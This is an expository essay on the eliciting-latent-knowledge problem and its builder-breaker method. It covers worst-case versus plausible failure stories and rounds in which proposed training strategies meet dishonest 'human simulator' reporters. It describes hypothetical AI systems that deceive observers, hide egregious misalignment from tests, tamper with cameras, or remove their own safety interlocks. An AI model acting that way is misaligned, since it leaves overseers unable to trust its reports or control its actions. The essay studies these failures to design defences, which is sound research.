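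A builder could also object that Ofer considers only two reasons to trust a helper, its weakness and the developers' ability to inspect it. A helper might instead be both capable and safe because it was produced by a good enough training method, which is what the builder is trying to find. This reply works if the method is safe without helpers, but not if it needs trustworthy helpers to make anything trustworthy, because the first useful helper would then have to come from somewhere else. Pace had a related doubt about Christiano's whole line of research. He wasn't sure that AI assistants were the right next step after human feedback, since relying on them might assume that researchers already know how to align them.

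Chen, Wen and Kirchner's August 2026 report on AI agents that work as alignment researchers gives some evidence of how useful helpers can be. The agents proposed training methods and data to reduce ten measurable failures in other models, including deception and sycophancy, without much loss of general capability. Their best methods significantly reduced the failures. The improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents had not trained against, to multi-turn audits of the models' behaviour, and to models up to 4.7 times larger than the original targets.

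These agents seem to have the first of Ofer's two properties, at least for failures that public benchmarks can measure. Good results on the target models don't establish the second, because they don't show whether researchers could have detected egregious misalignment in the agents themselves. To use Ofer's story against a scheme built on such agents, a breaker would have to describe an agent that is egregiously misaligned, proposes methods that pass all these tests, and gives the researchers no sign that anything is wrong.

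## What "plausible" excludes, compared with full worst-case analysis

A breaker could try to defeat every scheme that relies on AI agents by claiming that the agents might be misaligned in a way no test reveals. Whether this is fair depends on which situations a failure story may use.

Call the set of allowed situations *W*. The builder is looking for a training strategy *a* that is safe in every situation *w* in this set:

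∃*a* ∀*w* ∈ *W*: Safe(*a*, *w*)

"Safe" here means meeting both of Christiano's conditions, so a strategy also fails in *w* if it is uncompetitive there. In a full worst-case analysis, *W* contains every logically possible situation. Under the plausible failure story criterion, *W* contains only situations consistent with what people know about the world and with any assumptions the researchers have declared.

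The builder has to find one strategy for the whole set of situations, because developers won't know in advance which one they are in. Choosing a strategy after seeing the situation would be much easier.

### How one situation can change the verdict

Researchers can look for such a strategy using counterexample-guided search, which a commenter on *My research methodology* described. Computer scientists also use this method to generate programs and check them for errors. The researchers look for bad situations only inside *W*, so whether the search succeeds can depend on what *W* contains.

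In this made-up example, the owner of a diamond has three ways to check on it, and a thief has four ways to steal it. A check is safe if the owner finds out about the theft.

| Check | Thief takes the diamond in full view | Thief puts a picture of it in front of the camera | Thief leaves a glass copy | Thief conjures a perfect copy out of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Safe | Fails | Fails | Fails |
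| Camera and a visitor | Safe | Safe | Fails | Fails |
| Camera and a visitor who tests the stone | Safe | Safe | Safe | Fails |

The owner starts with the camera. The breaker points to the picture, so the owner adds a visitor who walks around the pedestal. The breaker points to the glass copy, so the owner asks the visitor to test the stone. Only the conjured copy is left. If *W* includes it, every check fails somewhere and the owner has no solution. If the breaker can't use it, because nobody can create a diamond out of nothing, the owner has found a check that works. The two cases use the same checks and differ only in the last column.

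A glass copy is physically possible, and nothing people know about thieves rules it out. To cross it out as well and skip testing the stone, the owner would have to declare an assumption that thieves don't use glass.

### Why some situations must be out of bounds

A breaker who could use every logically possible situation would beat anyone who trains models on examples. Suppose *g* is a reporter that always answers honestly, and *x*₀ is an input that isn't in the training data. Define another reporter *b* as follows:

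*b*(*x*) = *g*(*x*) for every *x* other than *x*₀, and *b*(*x*₀) is a false answer.

Both reporters have the same loss because training never tests them on *x*₀. The builder can add *x*₀ to the data, but no finite data set covers every possible video, so the breaker can move the false answer to an input that is still missing. Since it is logically possible that training produces *b*, the breaker wins every round.

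The reporter that says "banana" in 2022 is a reporter of this kind. Christiano and colleagues mention two sorts of regularization that might prevent it: early stopping, which ends training before the model has fitted every quirk of the data, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. They accept that without something like regularization, or a hypothesis about which models gradient descent tends to find, the builder has no hope of getting a reporter that generalises beyond its training data. So the breaker's failure story has to be consistent with some facts about training as well as facts about the world outside the computer.

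A commenter on *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, a 2021 post by Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks that machine learning problems are usually impossible to solve under worst-case assumptions. The commenter bases this on the no free lunch theorem, according to which no learning method predicts unseen cases better than any other if every possible world counts equally. For each world in which the next answer is "yes", there is another that fits the same data but has the answer "no".

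Another commenter replied that it depends on what researchers want to guarantee. Nobody can promise good predictions in every world, but a method can have low *regret*, meaning it does almost as well as the best of some fixed set of alternatives. The commenter hoped that asking for a robot that doesn't deliberately murder its owner, even in the worst case, would be similarly sensible, though it wasn't yet clear whether anyone could build one.

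Christiano has much the same intuition. Asked whether engineers should be able to design a bridge that stands up even in the worst case, he would wonder why that should be possible, since a heavy enough load will break any bridge. He compares egregious misalignment to a different kind of failure, in which someone unzips a malicious file and their computer starts sending every keystroke to a remote server. He thinks correctly written code should be able to prevent this, whatever turns out to be true about compression. He thinks egregious misalignment may also be one of the few failures that are so clearly different from what people want that they can hope to avoid them even in the worst case.

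This is a reason to ask for less than perfect behaviour, but it doesn't remove the need to restrict *W*. The breaker could redefine *b* to launch a coup, instead of giving a false answer, when it sees *x*₀.

### What the breaker can't use

Taken together, *My research methodology* and the ELK report exclude five kinds of story:

- Stories that contradict themselves. Christiano's computer that simulates every atom in the world, including its own, is an example.
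- Stories that are physically impossible, such as the one about the conjured diamond.
- Stories that conflict with what people know about the world or about machine learning. The banana reporter belongs here. So does a reporter that can do exact inference in the human's Bayes net whatever it sees, because if the camera showed it an encrypted message, it would have to work out what the message said.
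- Stories in which the model is too weak to matter. Christiano doesn't think an alignment method has to work for models that can't speak a natural language or roughly understand what people want.
- Stories that violate an assumption the researchers have declared.

The rule about weak models allows models that think in very simple ways, as long as they are very capable. Christiano's stories often involve such models, for example ones that deduce things from a list of axioms. The breaker can't explain a disaster by saying that the model was too stupid to understand what anyone wanted.

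The encrypted message example stops the breaker from giving a bad reporter unlimited powers of inference, but Christiano and colleagues point out that the reporter may never need them. If the honest reporter can't read the message either, the bad one is at no disadvantage when it fails to decipher it.

### Strange and unlikely stories

Researchers who use the criterion don't dismiss a story for being strange or unlikely. Christiano and colleagues defend their test case with the enormous Bayes net by arguing that a training strategy has to cope with a predictor of this kind "regardless of how likely that is". ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* (2022), which invited outsiders to suggest strategies, also concedes that such situations "may or may not come up in practice".

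In the diamond example, suppose 99 out of 100 thieves grab the stone in full view. The camera alone would then catch 99% of thefts, which might be good enough for an insurance company. Relying on the camera still loses in the first round, because the breaker needs only one situation in *W* where that check fails.

In practice, a minimum probability would reward the breaker for staying vague, which would give the builder less to check. The builder can ask for more detail about any part of a story, and each added detail makes the whole story less likely. If the breaker adds 20 details, each with an even chance of being right given the ones before it, the finished story has a probability of about one in a million. A vaguer story about the same failure would be far more likely, so it could meet a minimum that the detailed one missed.

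Unlikely failures can also add up. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Shlegeris gives the example of a terrorist who joins an AI's data-labeling team and poisons the training data. Shlegeris doesn't think this is a very likely way for the world to end, but he thinks there are probably 100 other scenarios about as plausible, and that it's worth some people's time to prevent them. If each of 100 independent failures had a 1% chance, the chance of at least one would be about 63%.

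Ignoring probability, however, means that a single failure story rules out both a strategy that fails in one situation in a billion and a strategy that fails half the time. Anyone choosing between them for a real system would need another way to find out which was which.

Engineers who run large websites often set aside, say, the slowest 1% of requests and look at the slowest of the rest. A commenter on *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* places this between worst-case and average-case analysis and thinks theorists have neglected it. Alignment researchers would have trouble borrowing the idea because they would need to know how likely each situation was before setting aside the rarest ones. Engineers can measure their requests, but researchers have no comparable data on the first very powerful AI systems.

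### Who has to prove what

Christiano treats a story as "basically plausible until proven implausible", which he called a pretty low bar. Once the breaker has explained how the failure comes about, the story counts unless the builder can find something wrong with it. This rule matters most for a story that nobody can refute but nobody can show to be consistent. If the breaker had the burden of proof instead, such a story wouldn't count until somebody had filled in every detail, which nobody can do for a story about a whole world.

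So in practice *W* contains every situation that nobody has shown to conflict with what people know. This includes some situations that do conflict with that knowledge, because some contradictions are hard to find. For example, Christiano told the story about the simulated atoms before he noticed it was impossible.

The set of plausible failure stories can also change as people learn more. Suppose researchers discovered that gradient descent strongly favours reporters that reuse the predictor's conclusions over reporters that work out what a person would believe. The human simulator story might then become implausible, and the baseline strategy could get through a round that it lost in 2021. This wouldn't require proof that the baseline is safe in general, and the breaker would then look for another story.

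### A scale from naive alignment to security mindset

Another commenter on *My research methodology* asked Christiano how his standard compared with others, and suggested a scale with five levels:

1. Naive alignment: the researchers are satisfied once they can tell a story about how their scheme works.
2. Typical-case alignment: they have tried hard to think of ways it could fail, and failure still doesn't seem to be the most likely outcome.
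3. Worst-case alignment: they have tried hard and can't think of any plausible way it could fail.
4. Ordinary paranoia: they can't think of any way it could fail that is logically and physically possible.
5. Security mindset: they also have an argument that it won't fail, based on concrete premises that are each very likely to be true.

The commenter expected many AI labs to settle for naive alignment, and the better ones, with big and well-respected safety teams, to reach typical-case alignment. To the commenter, Yudkowsky's institute seemed to advocate security mindset. Christiano's experience at OpenAI illustrates the gap between typical-case and worst-case alignment. A colleague there was never as worried as he was about the problems with iterated amplification, partly because the colleague just wanted something good enough to work in practice.

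The commenter classified Christiano's method as worst-case alignment, but noted that this depended on what "plausible" means. The method becomes ordinary paranoia if almost anything counts as plausible, and typical-case alignment if only fairly likely failures count.

Christiano answered that he didn't see much difference between worst-case alignment and ordinary paranoia. He thought plausibility was a spectrum and researchers didn't need to draw a firm line. He was fine with the most plausible failure they could find becoming less and less plausible over time, since the goal was to make it obviously and completely implausible. He saw security mindset as a more distant stopping point, and expected experiments to replace much of this kind of theory before anyone reached it.

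This is a reasonable answer as long as the stories that defeat strategies are clearly plausible. A slightly stricter standard of plausibility wouldn't save the baseline strategy, because the human simulator doesn't depend on a borderline detail. The answer is also cautious, since a researcher who finds a borderline story keeps working instead of declaring success. It would be less helpful near the end of the search, when two people might agree on every fact about a story and still disagree about whether it was implausible enough to ignore.

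But worst-case alignment and ordinary paranoia can differ a great deal. For example, a reporter that says "banana" in 2022 is logically and physically possible. If ordinary paranoia means taking every such possibility seriously, no strategy that learns from examples can satisfy it. Christiano and colleagues can set this reporter aside only because they also rely on what they know about training.

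In effect, they hold the two halves of a story to different standards. The test case can be almost anything that is consistent and physically possible, although they add that Bayes nets seem a plausible way to reason about some parts of the world. The standard for the bad model is stricter: there must be some reason training would produce it, or at least no reason training would avoid it. Christiano's relaxed attitude about where to draw the line works well for the test case, where the question is how strange a world the breaker may describe, but for the bad model the builder and the breaker need to agree on what training might produce.

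People who expect the baseline to work may see the human simulator as a less far-fetched version of the banana reporter, one that could exist but that ordinary training would avoid. Christiano and colleagues see an important difference, because the human simulator follows a simple rule and even has an advantage if the labels contain mistakes. Neither side has shown which reporter training would produce. The breaker wins because the builder has the burden of proof, so a reader who thinks the breaker should have it could accept every step of the story and still reject the verdict.

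### Adding assumptions

When Christiano runs out of strategies and rechecks his failure stories, he sometimes adds an assumption about the world that he thinks makes alignment possible. He then throws out every story that violates that assumption.

Christiano's example in *My research methodology* is the strategy-stealing assumption. It holds, roughly, that people with an aligned AI could use any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the future, and do about as well. Christiano and colleagues make two related assumptions when they argue that honest answers to simple questions might be enough to guide a powerful AI. The first is that it is fairly easy to keep people safe and reasonably happy while an AI carries out complicated plans to gain influence for them. The second is that people would be content with AI systems that look after the basics and mostly wait for future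 humans to work out what else is good.

Without assumptions like these, a breaker could tell this story about any solution to ELK. An AI answers every question honestly and does its best for its owners, but keeping them alive takes so many resources that it falls behind rival systems with nobody to look after, which take over. The story is physically possible, and a better way to train the reporter wouldn't prevent it. The strategy-stealing assumption removes it from *W*, so the builder can work on honesty.

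In exchange, the builder gets a weaker result. Let *S* be the set of situations in which the assumption is true. The builder now only has to find a strategy that is safe in every situation in both *W* and *S* (*W* ∩ *S*). If the real world is not in *S*, the result does not show that the strategy is safe. This is one reason Christiano wants researchers to discuss their assumptions concretely. When they dismiss a story as unrealistic, they should be able to name the assumption it violates and explain why it is acceptable for the strategy to produce a misaligned AI when that assumption is false.

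A researcher can also take the worst case for one feature of a problem and make ordinary assumptions about the rest. The commenter who brought up the no free lunch theorem on *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* had once written a paper that made as few statistical assumptions as possible and took the worst case everywhere else. Those few assumptions weren't reasonable, and the method was far too brittle in practice. Similarly, the ELK report takes the worst case for how the predictor thinks but mostly assumes that the labels are perfect. Christiano and colleagues defend the assumption about labels partly by arguing that there are many plausible ways to reduce labelling errors, and that the problem seems hard enough even with perfect labels.

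Another reader of *My research methodology* thought that the alignment community was far too reluctant to add assumptions. The commenter had designed an agent with three safety interlocks, which make it less intelligent in specific ways to make it easier to control. The agent chooses actions by predicting what its cameras will show. In theory, it could choose a sequence of actions that changes its own computer and removes the interlocks, because it wrongly predicts that the sequence would leave the computer untouched and produce more paperclips than any other plan. The commenter wanted to assume that this risk was very low, and asked whether Christiano's method allowed that assumption.

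The assumption "this failure is very unlikely" doesn't fit the criterion as it stands, because it is only a judgment about one story. The strategy-stealing assumption, by contrast, describes what the world is like, so researchers can check whether a given story violates it. If a builder could dismiss one story as very unlikely, they could dismiss every story that way, and the game would turn into an argument about probabilities.

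The builder could keep most of the idea by turning it into a claim about models, for example that any model accurate enough to plan paperclip production can also predict what happens when somebody tampers with its computer. The breaker could then look for a model that can do the first but not the second. Researchers could also test the claim with simulations and experiments on trained models, as the commenter proposes. Christiano would probably welcome that, since he said he would be thrilled if an alignment scheme ended up depending on clearly defined, measurable quantities.

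### Worst cases with exact definitions

Theorists who study algorithms also judge them by their worst case, but they know exactly what *W* contains, so they never have to discuss whether a case is plausible. Take insertion sort, which sorts a list by moving each item leftwards until it is in the right place. For a list of 10 different numbers, *W* is the set of all 3,628,800 possible orders. A list in reverse order requires 45 comparisons, and no order requires more. A shuffled list has only one chance in 3,628,800 of being in reverse order, but theorists count that case anyway, ignoring probability just as Christiano does.

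Christiano calls this a real and big difference, and expects it to make traditional theorists much harder to win over. Nobody has defined exactly what a plausible story is, or which assumptions about reality an alignment algorithm can use. He thinks this vagueness is a good reason to be more sceptical about worst-case alignment than about other theoretical problems. He still feels that there is some precise underlying problem, and that researchers are searching for it.

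He finds a precedent in the early days of modern cryptography, when, he says, researchers more or less told stories about how somebody might learn something about a secret. They only gradually arrived at definitions such as semantic security. An encryption scheme is semantically secure if an eavesdropper who sees the encrypted message can't efficiently work out anything about its contents that they couldn't have worked out without it. The word "efficiently" restricts *W* in much the same way as "plausible" does. An eavesdropper with unlimited time could try every possible key, so cryptographers exclude that eavesdropper.

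Most of theoretical computer science gets through the storytelling stage quickly. Christiano thinks this is partly because theorists have become less willing to work on things that are hard to formalize. He also points out that very few people have tried his approach to alignment, so its storytelling stage may not be taking unusually long.

Wei Dai, who wrote a widely used cryptography library, said the comparison with cryptography had made him much more pessimistic, and asked why it hadn't done the same to Christiano. Christiano replied that security proofs don't cover every attack. He expected that, for almost any practical system with a security proof, a layperson with some theoretical background could quickly describe an attack the proof didn't rule out. When they discussed SSH, a standard way to log in to a remote computer, Christiano guessed that somebody already knew of an important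 weakness that the formal model left out.

An exact definition of *W* can therefore be too narrow, and a proof that relies on it won't cover anything the definition missed. In the ELK game, nobody has fixed the list of situations, so a breaker who thinks of a new kind of attack can use it without first persuading anyone to change a definition.

### Existing and being common

Shlegeris wrote *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* because he thought people often confused different reasons for assuming the worst. One reason is that an opponent may be looking for the worst case. If ten smart people check an unaligned AI's plans for hidden traps, the AI will probably find a trap they miss. This is true even though only a tiny fraction of possible plans are dangerous, because the AI is searching for those plans.

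Training is different because gradient descent isn't adversarial. Shlegeris argues that if half of the models it might find were aligned, people would have a 50% chance of surviving. The risk from dangerous models that could get through training depends on "how common they are, not whether they exist at all".

Under the plausible failure story criterion, the breaker only has to describe a bad model that training could produce, so the story is nearly worthless as an estimate of risk. If training would produce that model once in a million runs, developers who used the rejected strategy would almost certainly be fine.

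Shlegeris gives another reason for assuming the worst, and it suits the criterion better. When cryptographers invented public-key encryption, they assumed that an eavesdropper could read every message, although most of the time nobody is listening. This simple, pessimistic assumption meant that they would either find a method that also worked in easier cases or learn that they had to keep eavesdroppers out some other way. He thinks alignment researchers who look for competitive methods are often doing the same. They want a method that would work even if countries and companies didn't coordinate at all, though they don't necessarily expect that to happen.

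Mary Phuong, another alignment researcher, suggested to Shlegeris that there are two questions: when to believe things will go badly, and when to work on the worlds in which they do. The criterion applies to the second question. A breaker who wins a round has found a situation worth working on, even if they don't expect it to happen.

Shlegeris suggests that when someone finds a story far-fetched, such a researcher should agree that the situation is surprisingly bad. The researcher can then reply that a method that handles it will probably work whatever the facts turn out to be, and that nobody has yet shown that the pessimistic assumptions make the problem impossible. The reply depends on that last point, but the commenter who cited the no free lunch theorem expects most worst-case assumptions to make the problem entirely impossible. The commenter also thinks that many assumptions based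 on experiments will hold all the way to human-level AI. If so, *W* is still too large, and the builder should ask for more assumptions.

Christiano acknowledged that many people respond to his method by saying that any algorithm must be egregiously misaligned under some conditions. In 2021 he gave the task about a 50% chance of being possible, an estimate he said came largely from "a soup of optimistic intuitions".

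## Rounds on better training data in the ELK report

The human simulator got a perfect score in the first round of the ELK game because every label recorded what a person believed after seeing the actions and the video. The builder next proposes collecting labels from someone who knows more than the person watching. If the training set included correctly labeled episodes that would fool an observer, the human simulator would get them wrong and the direct translator would get them right.

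Christiano and colleagues try three ways of collecting such labels. Each defeats the bad reporter from the previous round, but the breaker finds another problem each time.

### A human operates the vault

The builder first proposes that a trusted person operate the SmartVault and try to fool the people watching. The operator, rather than an observer, then labels the episode. Operators know more because they chose their actions to have a particular effect. For example, someone who deliberately tampers with the camera knows they did so, even if the video shows no sign of it.

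Suppose there are 100 vulnerabilities in the camera's software that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and bases a plan on number 9. The observer thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of any of them, and concludes that nobody has tampered with the camera. The human simulator gives the observer's answer, so it gets this episode wrong.

If the observer's three ideas were drawn at random from the 100, they would include number 9 only 3% of the time, so the human simulator would be wrong on about 97% of episodes like this one. The direct translator reports the tampering whenever the predictor has detected it. It will be wrong when operators occasionally find a trick that the predictor also misses, but its overall loss should still be much lower.

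The breaker replies with a more thorough human simulator, a reporter that uses human concepts more systematically than any person would. The operator's plan surprised the observer, but it used only ideas already in the human Bayes net, and the observer could have followed an explanation of it. The reporter can therefore check for all 100 vulnerabilities, including number 9, and get the label right.

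Since the breaker can't assume exact inference, they settle for a reporter that does the best inference it can. This reporter will miss some of the operator's tricks, but Christiano and colleagues argue that it will miss them only when the predictor does. If a plan exploits vulnerability 9 and the predictor correctly forecasts a normal-looking video, the AI must have identified the vulnerability. A reporter trying its best to explain the same events should identify it too. If the predictor doesn't recognise the trick, the direct translator also gives the wrong answer. The two reporters therefore have the same loss in both cases.

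The two reporters give different answers when the SmartVault uses a trick that isn't among the 100. For example, a plan might corrupt the computer's memory by exploiting a fact about transistors, under conditions that look harmless to anyone who doesn't know the physics. The direct translator would report the tampering, but the breaker's reporter would find nothing wrong, because no amount of inference in the human Bayes net can reveal a fact that the net doesn't contain.

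A builder might object that this reporter learned to predict the labels of operators, who know what they did, so it should infer that somebody tampered with the camera on purpose. Christiano and colleagues answer that a human operator who took these actions would probably have found them by accident, and would be as surprised by the result as the observer. They admit that an accident isn't the most likely explanation. But the reporter has never seen anything so improbable in training, so it could easily answer as if the tampering were accidental. The true explanation might also be worse, for example that somebody has assassinated the operator and a more intelligent AI is now making the decisions.

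The breaker's story assumes that a reporter searching through human concepts can find every trick that the predictor recognises in training. This assumption is less secure than the tie in the first round. The predictor found vulnerability 9 using its own concepts, and a search through different concepts might not find it with a similar amount of work. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their argument skips over some important subtleties.

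The builder could win by finding episodes that the operator can label and the predictor understands, but that the breaker's reporter can't work out. An encrypted message wouldn't work, because the predictor can't read it either.

### AI assistants extend human understanding

The transistor trick works because people don't know the physics, so the builder proposes to teach them. Christiano and colleagues use "doing science" to mean all the ordinary ways people change their picture of the world, from reading books to running experiments. Ordinary science couldn't keep up with an AI that learns extremely quickly, so AI assistants would automate much of the work. With their help, the operator could use the transistor trick during training and label it correctly, and the reporter from the previous round would get it wrong.

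The assistants could themselves be dangerously misaligned. Researchers hope to prevent this with debate, iterated amplification or a related method called recursive reward modeling. Christiano and colleagues think these methods may have many problems or not work at all, but for this round they assume that the methods work, and that the assistants do science as well as they can and honestly describe what they find.

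Granting that debate works makes the breaker's story stronger. If the story relied on a dishonest assistant, the builder could reply with a better version of debate, and the two could argue about debate indefinitely. After this concession, no improvement to debate can rescue the proposal. The breaker can also defeat a whole family of training procedures without knowing their details. Christiano had spent some time looking for obstacles to debate and amplification, and he thought the most severe were those that remain even in this optimistic case.

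The remaining obstacle is the amount of computation required. Gradient descent found the predictor's Bayes net because it explained the training data very well, while science extends the human Bayes net through changes that people understand. Christiano and colleagues see no particular reason why these two processes should acquire the same knowledge with the same effort. Either might need less computation than the other, depending on the kind of knowledge. Training assistants that can teach people everything the predictor knows could therefore plausibly take far more computation than training the SmartVault's AI.

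The ELK report gives the example of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A model that could explain why a protein folds as it does might well cost much more to train than a more powerful AlphaFold that only made predictions. The report describes a possible future in which the best way to understand biology is to train large neural networks on it, and people know nothing about these networks except that they predict well.

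The vulnerabilities can illustrate the breaker's new story, with some made-up numbers. Suppose the assistants increase the number of vulnerabilities that people can understand from 100 to 1,000 before the computing budget runs out, while the predictor knows about 1,200. The new bad reporter does the best inference it can in this extended human Bayes net. If each reporter finds everything its concepts allow, the results look like this:

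| Reporter | Number 9 | Number 500 | Number 1,100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original human simulator | Usually misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Best inference in the original human Bayes net | Reports it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Best inference in the extended human Bayes net | Reports it | Reports it | Misses it |
| Direct translator | Reports it | Reports it | Reports it |

During training, an operator with assistants can correctly label the first 1,000 vulnerabilities. These labels rule out the first two reporters but can't distinguish between the last two. If the SmartVault later exploits vulnerability 1,100, only the direct translator will report it.

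### What the builder would have to prove

The breaker wins this round only if gradient descent could plausibly learn something useful far more efficiently than science could. Christiano and colleagues say in footnote 35 that this at least "superficially looks plausible". They give no proof, but the builder can't yet show that a breaker is wrong to answer "no" to every experiment the builder suggests.

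A general argument that people can learn anything gradient descent can would have to cover cost as well. People might learn everything eventually and still go far over budget. If *C* is the computation needed to train the unaligned benchmark, the builder needs to prove something like this:

*For every body of knowledge that gradient descent can acquire with computation C, assistants can teach it to people using an additional amount of computation that is small compared with C.*

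Ideally, the additional amount would grow more slowly than *C*, so that safety took up a shrinking share of the budget as models got bigger. The builder might need only a weaker claim that covers just the knowledge the SmartVault could use to fool people, but would then need a way to tell in advance which knowledge that was.

One way to prove the claim would be to follow gradient descent step by step and show that each small change to the network corresponds to something a person could learn with little extra effort. Christiano and colleagues see no such direct correspondence. The builder could instead ignore how training found the network and show that for every network that predicts well, there is another that predicts equally well, that people can understand, and that assistants can find with little effort. This would be a remarkable fact about neural networks, and nobody in the game argues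 for it.

The builder could also look for a contradiction in the breaker's answers. The predictor learned its extra facts because they improved its forecasts, so the breaker can't claim that these facts have no visible effects. The builder can then ask whether people who studied the same recordings would notice the pattern.

But the breaker could answer "yes" to that question without losing the argument. Suppose the predictor has learned a million small regularities, and assistants could explain any one of them for a thousandth of the cost of training the predictor. Explaining all of them would cost 1,000 times as much as training did. The breaker could then agree that people could learn each regularity, and say "no" only when the builder asked whether they could learn all of them within the budget.

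In this round, the breaker's "no" fills a gap in a story that already explains what the bad reporter does, why it gets a low loss and how it fails. The builder also learns from it that the next strategy must not depend on science to find the model. A breaker who only ever said "no" would not have told a story, and neither did Shah when he supposed that the developers had overlooked some unspecified circumstance.

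The story is still less specific than the one about vulnerability 9. The breaker doesn't name any knowledge that gradient descent can acquire with few resources and science can't. The comparison with AlphaFold makes the difference in resources easy to imagine, but it compares two hypothetical models, and nobody has measured what either would require. Someone who wants the breaker to carry more of the burden of proof has a better case here than in the first round.

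### Why the cost counts as a failure

With unlimited computation, the builder could answer this story by doing more science until people understood all 1,200 vulnerabilities. The LessWrong post *Surprised by ELK report's counterexample to Debate, IDA* therefore questions whether the story should count. Its author had expected to find a fundamental flaw in debate and IDA (another name for iterated amplification), but found only that they might need a lot of computation. The post argues that a well-designed scheme would insist on enough computation to make the reporter robust, or would use debate to choose the vault's actions in the first place.

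The author also points out that competitiveness hardly matters to someone guarding a diamond, who loses nothing if somebody else protects their own diamond more cheaply. The post illustrates this with a yacht party at which a SmartVault owner admits that his diamond is gone and that the vault's mechanical arm was holding a photo of the room in front of the camera. His friends remind him that he had told them they were wasting money by paying five times as much for a vault based on debate.

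The objection is right about the diamond, since an owner with no competitors might do well to pay five times as much. The competitiveness condition makes more sense in a world like Cakey's, where developers who pay for safety may fall behind others who don't, and the post's author guesses that Christiano and colleagues had the real world in mind. There, the breaker's story can end with developers either staying within the budget and getting a reporter that misses some of the tampering, or exceeding it and getting a safe system that may lose to a cheaper one. Using debate to choose actions could also make the vault less competitive, because it might have to give up effective plans that nobody could defend to a human judge.

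The size of the gap matters too. Developers might agree to pay five times as much, especially if they coordinated, but the gap in the breaker's story could be larger than that, and they probably wouldn't pay a million times as much.

Christiano guessed that helping people improve their understanding would fail even without the competitiveness condition, though he thought this was less obvious and that the counterexamples got weirder. For example, people and their assistants might never discover some things that gradient descent finds, however long they worked.

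Someone who worked on ELK in early 2022 later reviewed the report under ARC's announcement and found it strange that a single counterexample could rule out a proposal. The reviewer preferred to rank proposals by how much they are likely to reduce the chance of misalignment, and asked whether ARC ever did so, for instance by estimating that a strategy made the direct translator about 2% more likely. The proposals in the data rounds would fare better under such a ranking, because an operator can correctly label more situations than an observer can, and an operator with assistants can label more still. A developer who had to train a reporter tomorrow would have good reason to use both proposals, even though the builder loses both rounds.

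### Imitative generalization

If science takes too many resources, the builder can let gradient descent find the new picture of the world and ask people to adopt it. This is imitative generalization, the third proposal in Christiano's earlier post. In the ELK version, gradient descent searches for the change to the human Bayes net that would let a person with AI assistants make the best forecasts.

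The builder hopes to find the best Bayes net that the budget allows, instead of the best one that science can reach within it. The person then uses the new Bayes net to operate the SmartVault and label what happens. Assistants also help with this, because the change may be too large for a person to take in alone. An operator could then exploit vulnerability 1,100 during training, and the reporter from the second round would get it wrong. Christiano and colleagues consider this proposal even more speculative than debate or amplification, but they again assume that somebody can solve the technical problems.

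The breaker responds with an ontology mismatch, in which the AI's basic concepts don't line up with human ones. The builder wants a change that adds an account of transistors and leaves "diamond" and "robber" alone. But the best Bayes net for forecasting the video may have no nodes for diamonds or robbers. It might also keep those nodes but change what they mean, which would be just as bad, or worse if nobody noticed. As in Christiano's story about atoms, a person who adopted this net could forecast the video but wouldn't know where the diamond was, so they couldn't label the episode. The builder then has no labels that would expose the old reporter, so the breaker doesn't need a cleverer one.

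The builder might hope to use gradient descent only for narrow subjects such as transistors and leave the rest of the human picture of the world intact. Christiano and colleagues set this aside because they want a solution for the worst case, where AI systems quickly build broad, extremely useful pictures of the world that nobody can understand.

### Three kinds of ontology mismatch

The decision in the third round depends on whether the best model could plausibly work without concepts familiar to people. In the usual examples, people might think in terms of solid objects and liquids while an AI thinks in terms of atoms, or people might use the standard model of particle physics while the AI thinks in terms of vibrating strings.

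Christiano and colleagues find this picture useful but don't consider it very likely. They add that if it did happen, it would be an unusually good candidate for science beating gradient descent, especially if scientists kept track of how the new structures gave rise to the old ones. The right translation would also probably be fairly easy to pick out. The clearest example of a mismatch is therefore a poor example of the efficiency gap in the second round.

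A mismatch can also go the other way, if the AI uses higher-level ideas than people do. It might make long-term predictions from alien principles of sociology that don't involve what any individual wants or believes. It should also be able to predict what individual people would say. But if its principles were very different from human ones, training might still produce a reporter that outputs what people would believe instead of translating what the AI knows.

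Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy mismatches, which are neither higher-level nor lower-level and may not involve anything people would recognise as an abstraction. A model might mix its beliefs about the world with rules of thumb about how to think, or reason directly from tangled correlations with no hierarchy. They point to the large language models of 2021, in which researchers could recognise some internal structures but couldn't recognise many others. They accept that these models may mostly use human concepts that researchers haven't yet located, but think such optimistic stories may be "lacking in imagination".

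Any of the three mismatches could defeat imitative generalization. The researchers fear the messy one, but the breaker can describe the physical one much more precisely. In the game, a builder could fairly ask exactly how a tangle of correlations could forecast the video without containing anything that corresponds to a diamond.

### Recognising the right translation

The builder isn't necessarily stuck, because people may be able to understand a Bayes net they could never have discovered. Christiano and colleagues compare this to aliens who are simulating our universe giving us its source code, a computer to run it on and a program that turns the results into video. Working out the rules from scratch might have taken tens of thousands of years. But people who could watch the simulation might take only a few years to find the parts that correspond to tables, diamonds and themselves, and the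 right correspondence might be obvious once they saw it.

If people could recognise the right correspondence, the builder might be able to define a loss function that rewards a reporter for using it. Christiano and colleagues want to describe how people would recognise it for any Bayes net the breaker proposes, rather than hope it would be obvious. Nobody would have to carry out the whole procedure in practice, but they want to be convinced that a team of people with AI assistants could, given enough time.

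Without such a procedure, the builder still has the problem the game started with, a model that predicts extremely well but no reliable way to find out from it about the diamond. Christiano and colleagues call the task of matching the model's concepts to human ones "ontology identification". They were unsure how much of ELK this covers, estimating anywhere from 5% to 50% of the remaining difficulty. They also concluded that better data wouldn't be enough, and that training would need something else to favor the direct translator when both reporters give the same answers.

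## Rounds on penalising the dishonest reporter

When the human simulator and the direct translator give the same answers in training, the builder can still look at how they produce them. The builder now adds a regularizer, a term in the training objective that penalises some feature of the reporter's parameters or computation even when its answers are right. Training then minimises

total loss = question-answering loss + λ × penalty,

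where λ is a positive number that sets how much the penalty counts. With perfect labels, both reporters have the same question-answering loss, so training selects the one with the lower penalty. Changing λ makes no difference to which one that is.

The penalty applies only to the reporter. One reader of ARC's contest announcement asked why the builder may push training towards a slower, more complicated reporter but may not push the predictor towards human concepts. The answer was that the predictor does the valuable work, and restricting its concepts could make its forecasts much worse. The reporter should be a small addition. If training it takes 10% of the resources needed to train the predictor, doubling that amount only raises it to 20%.

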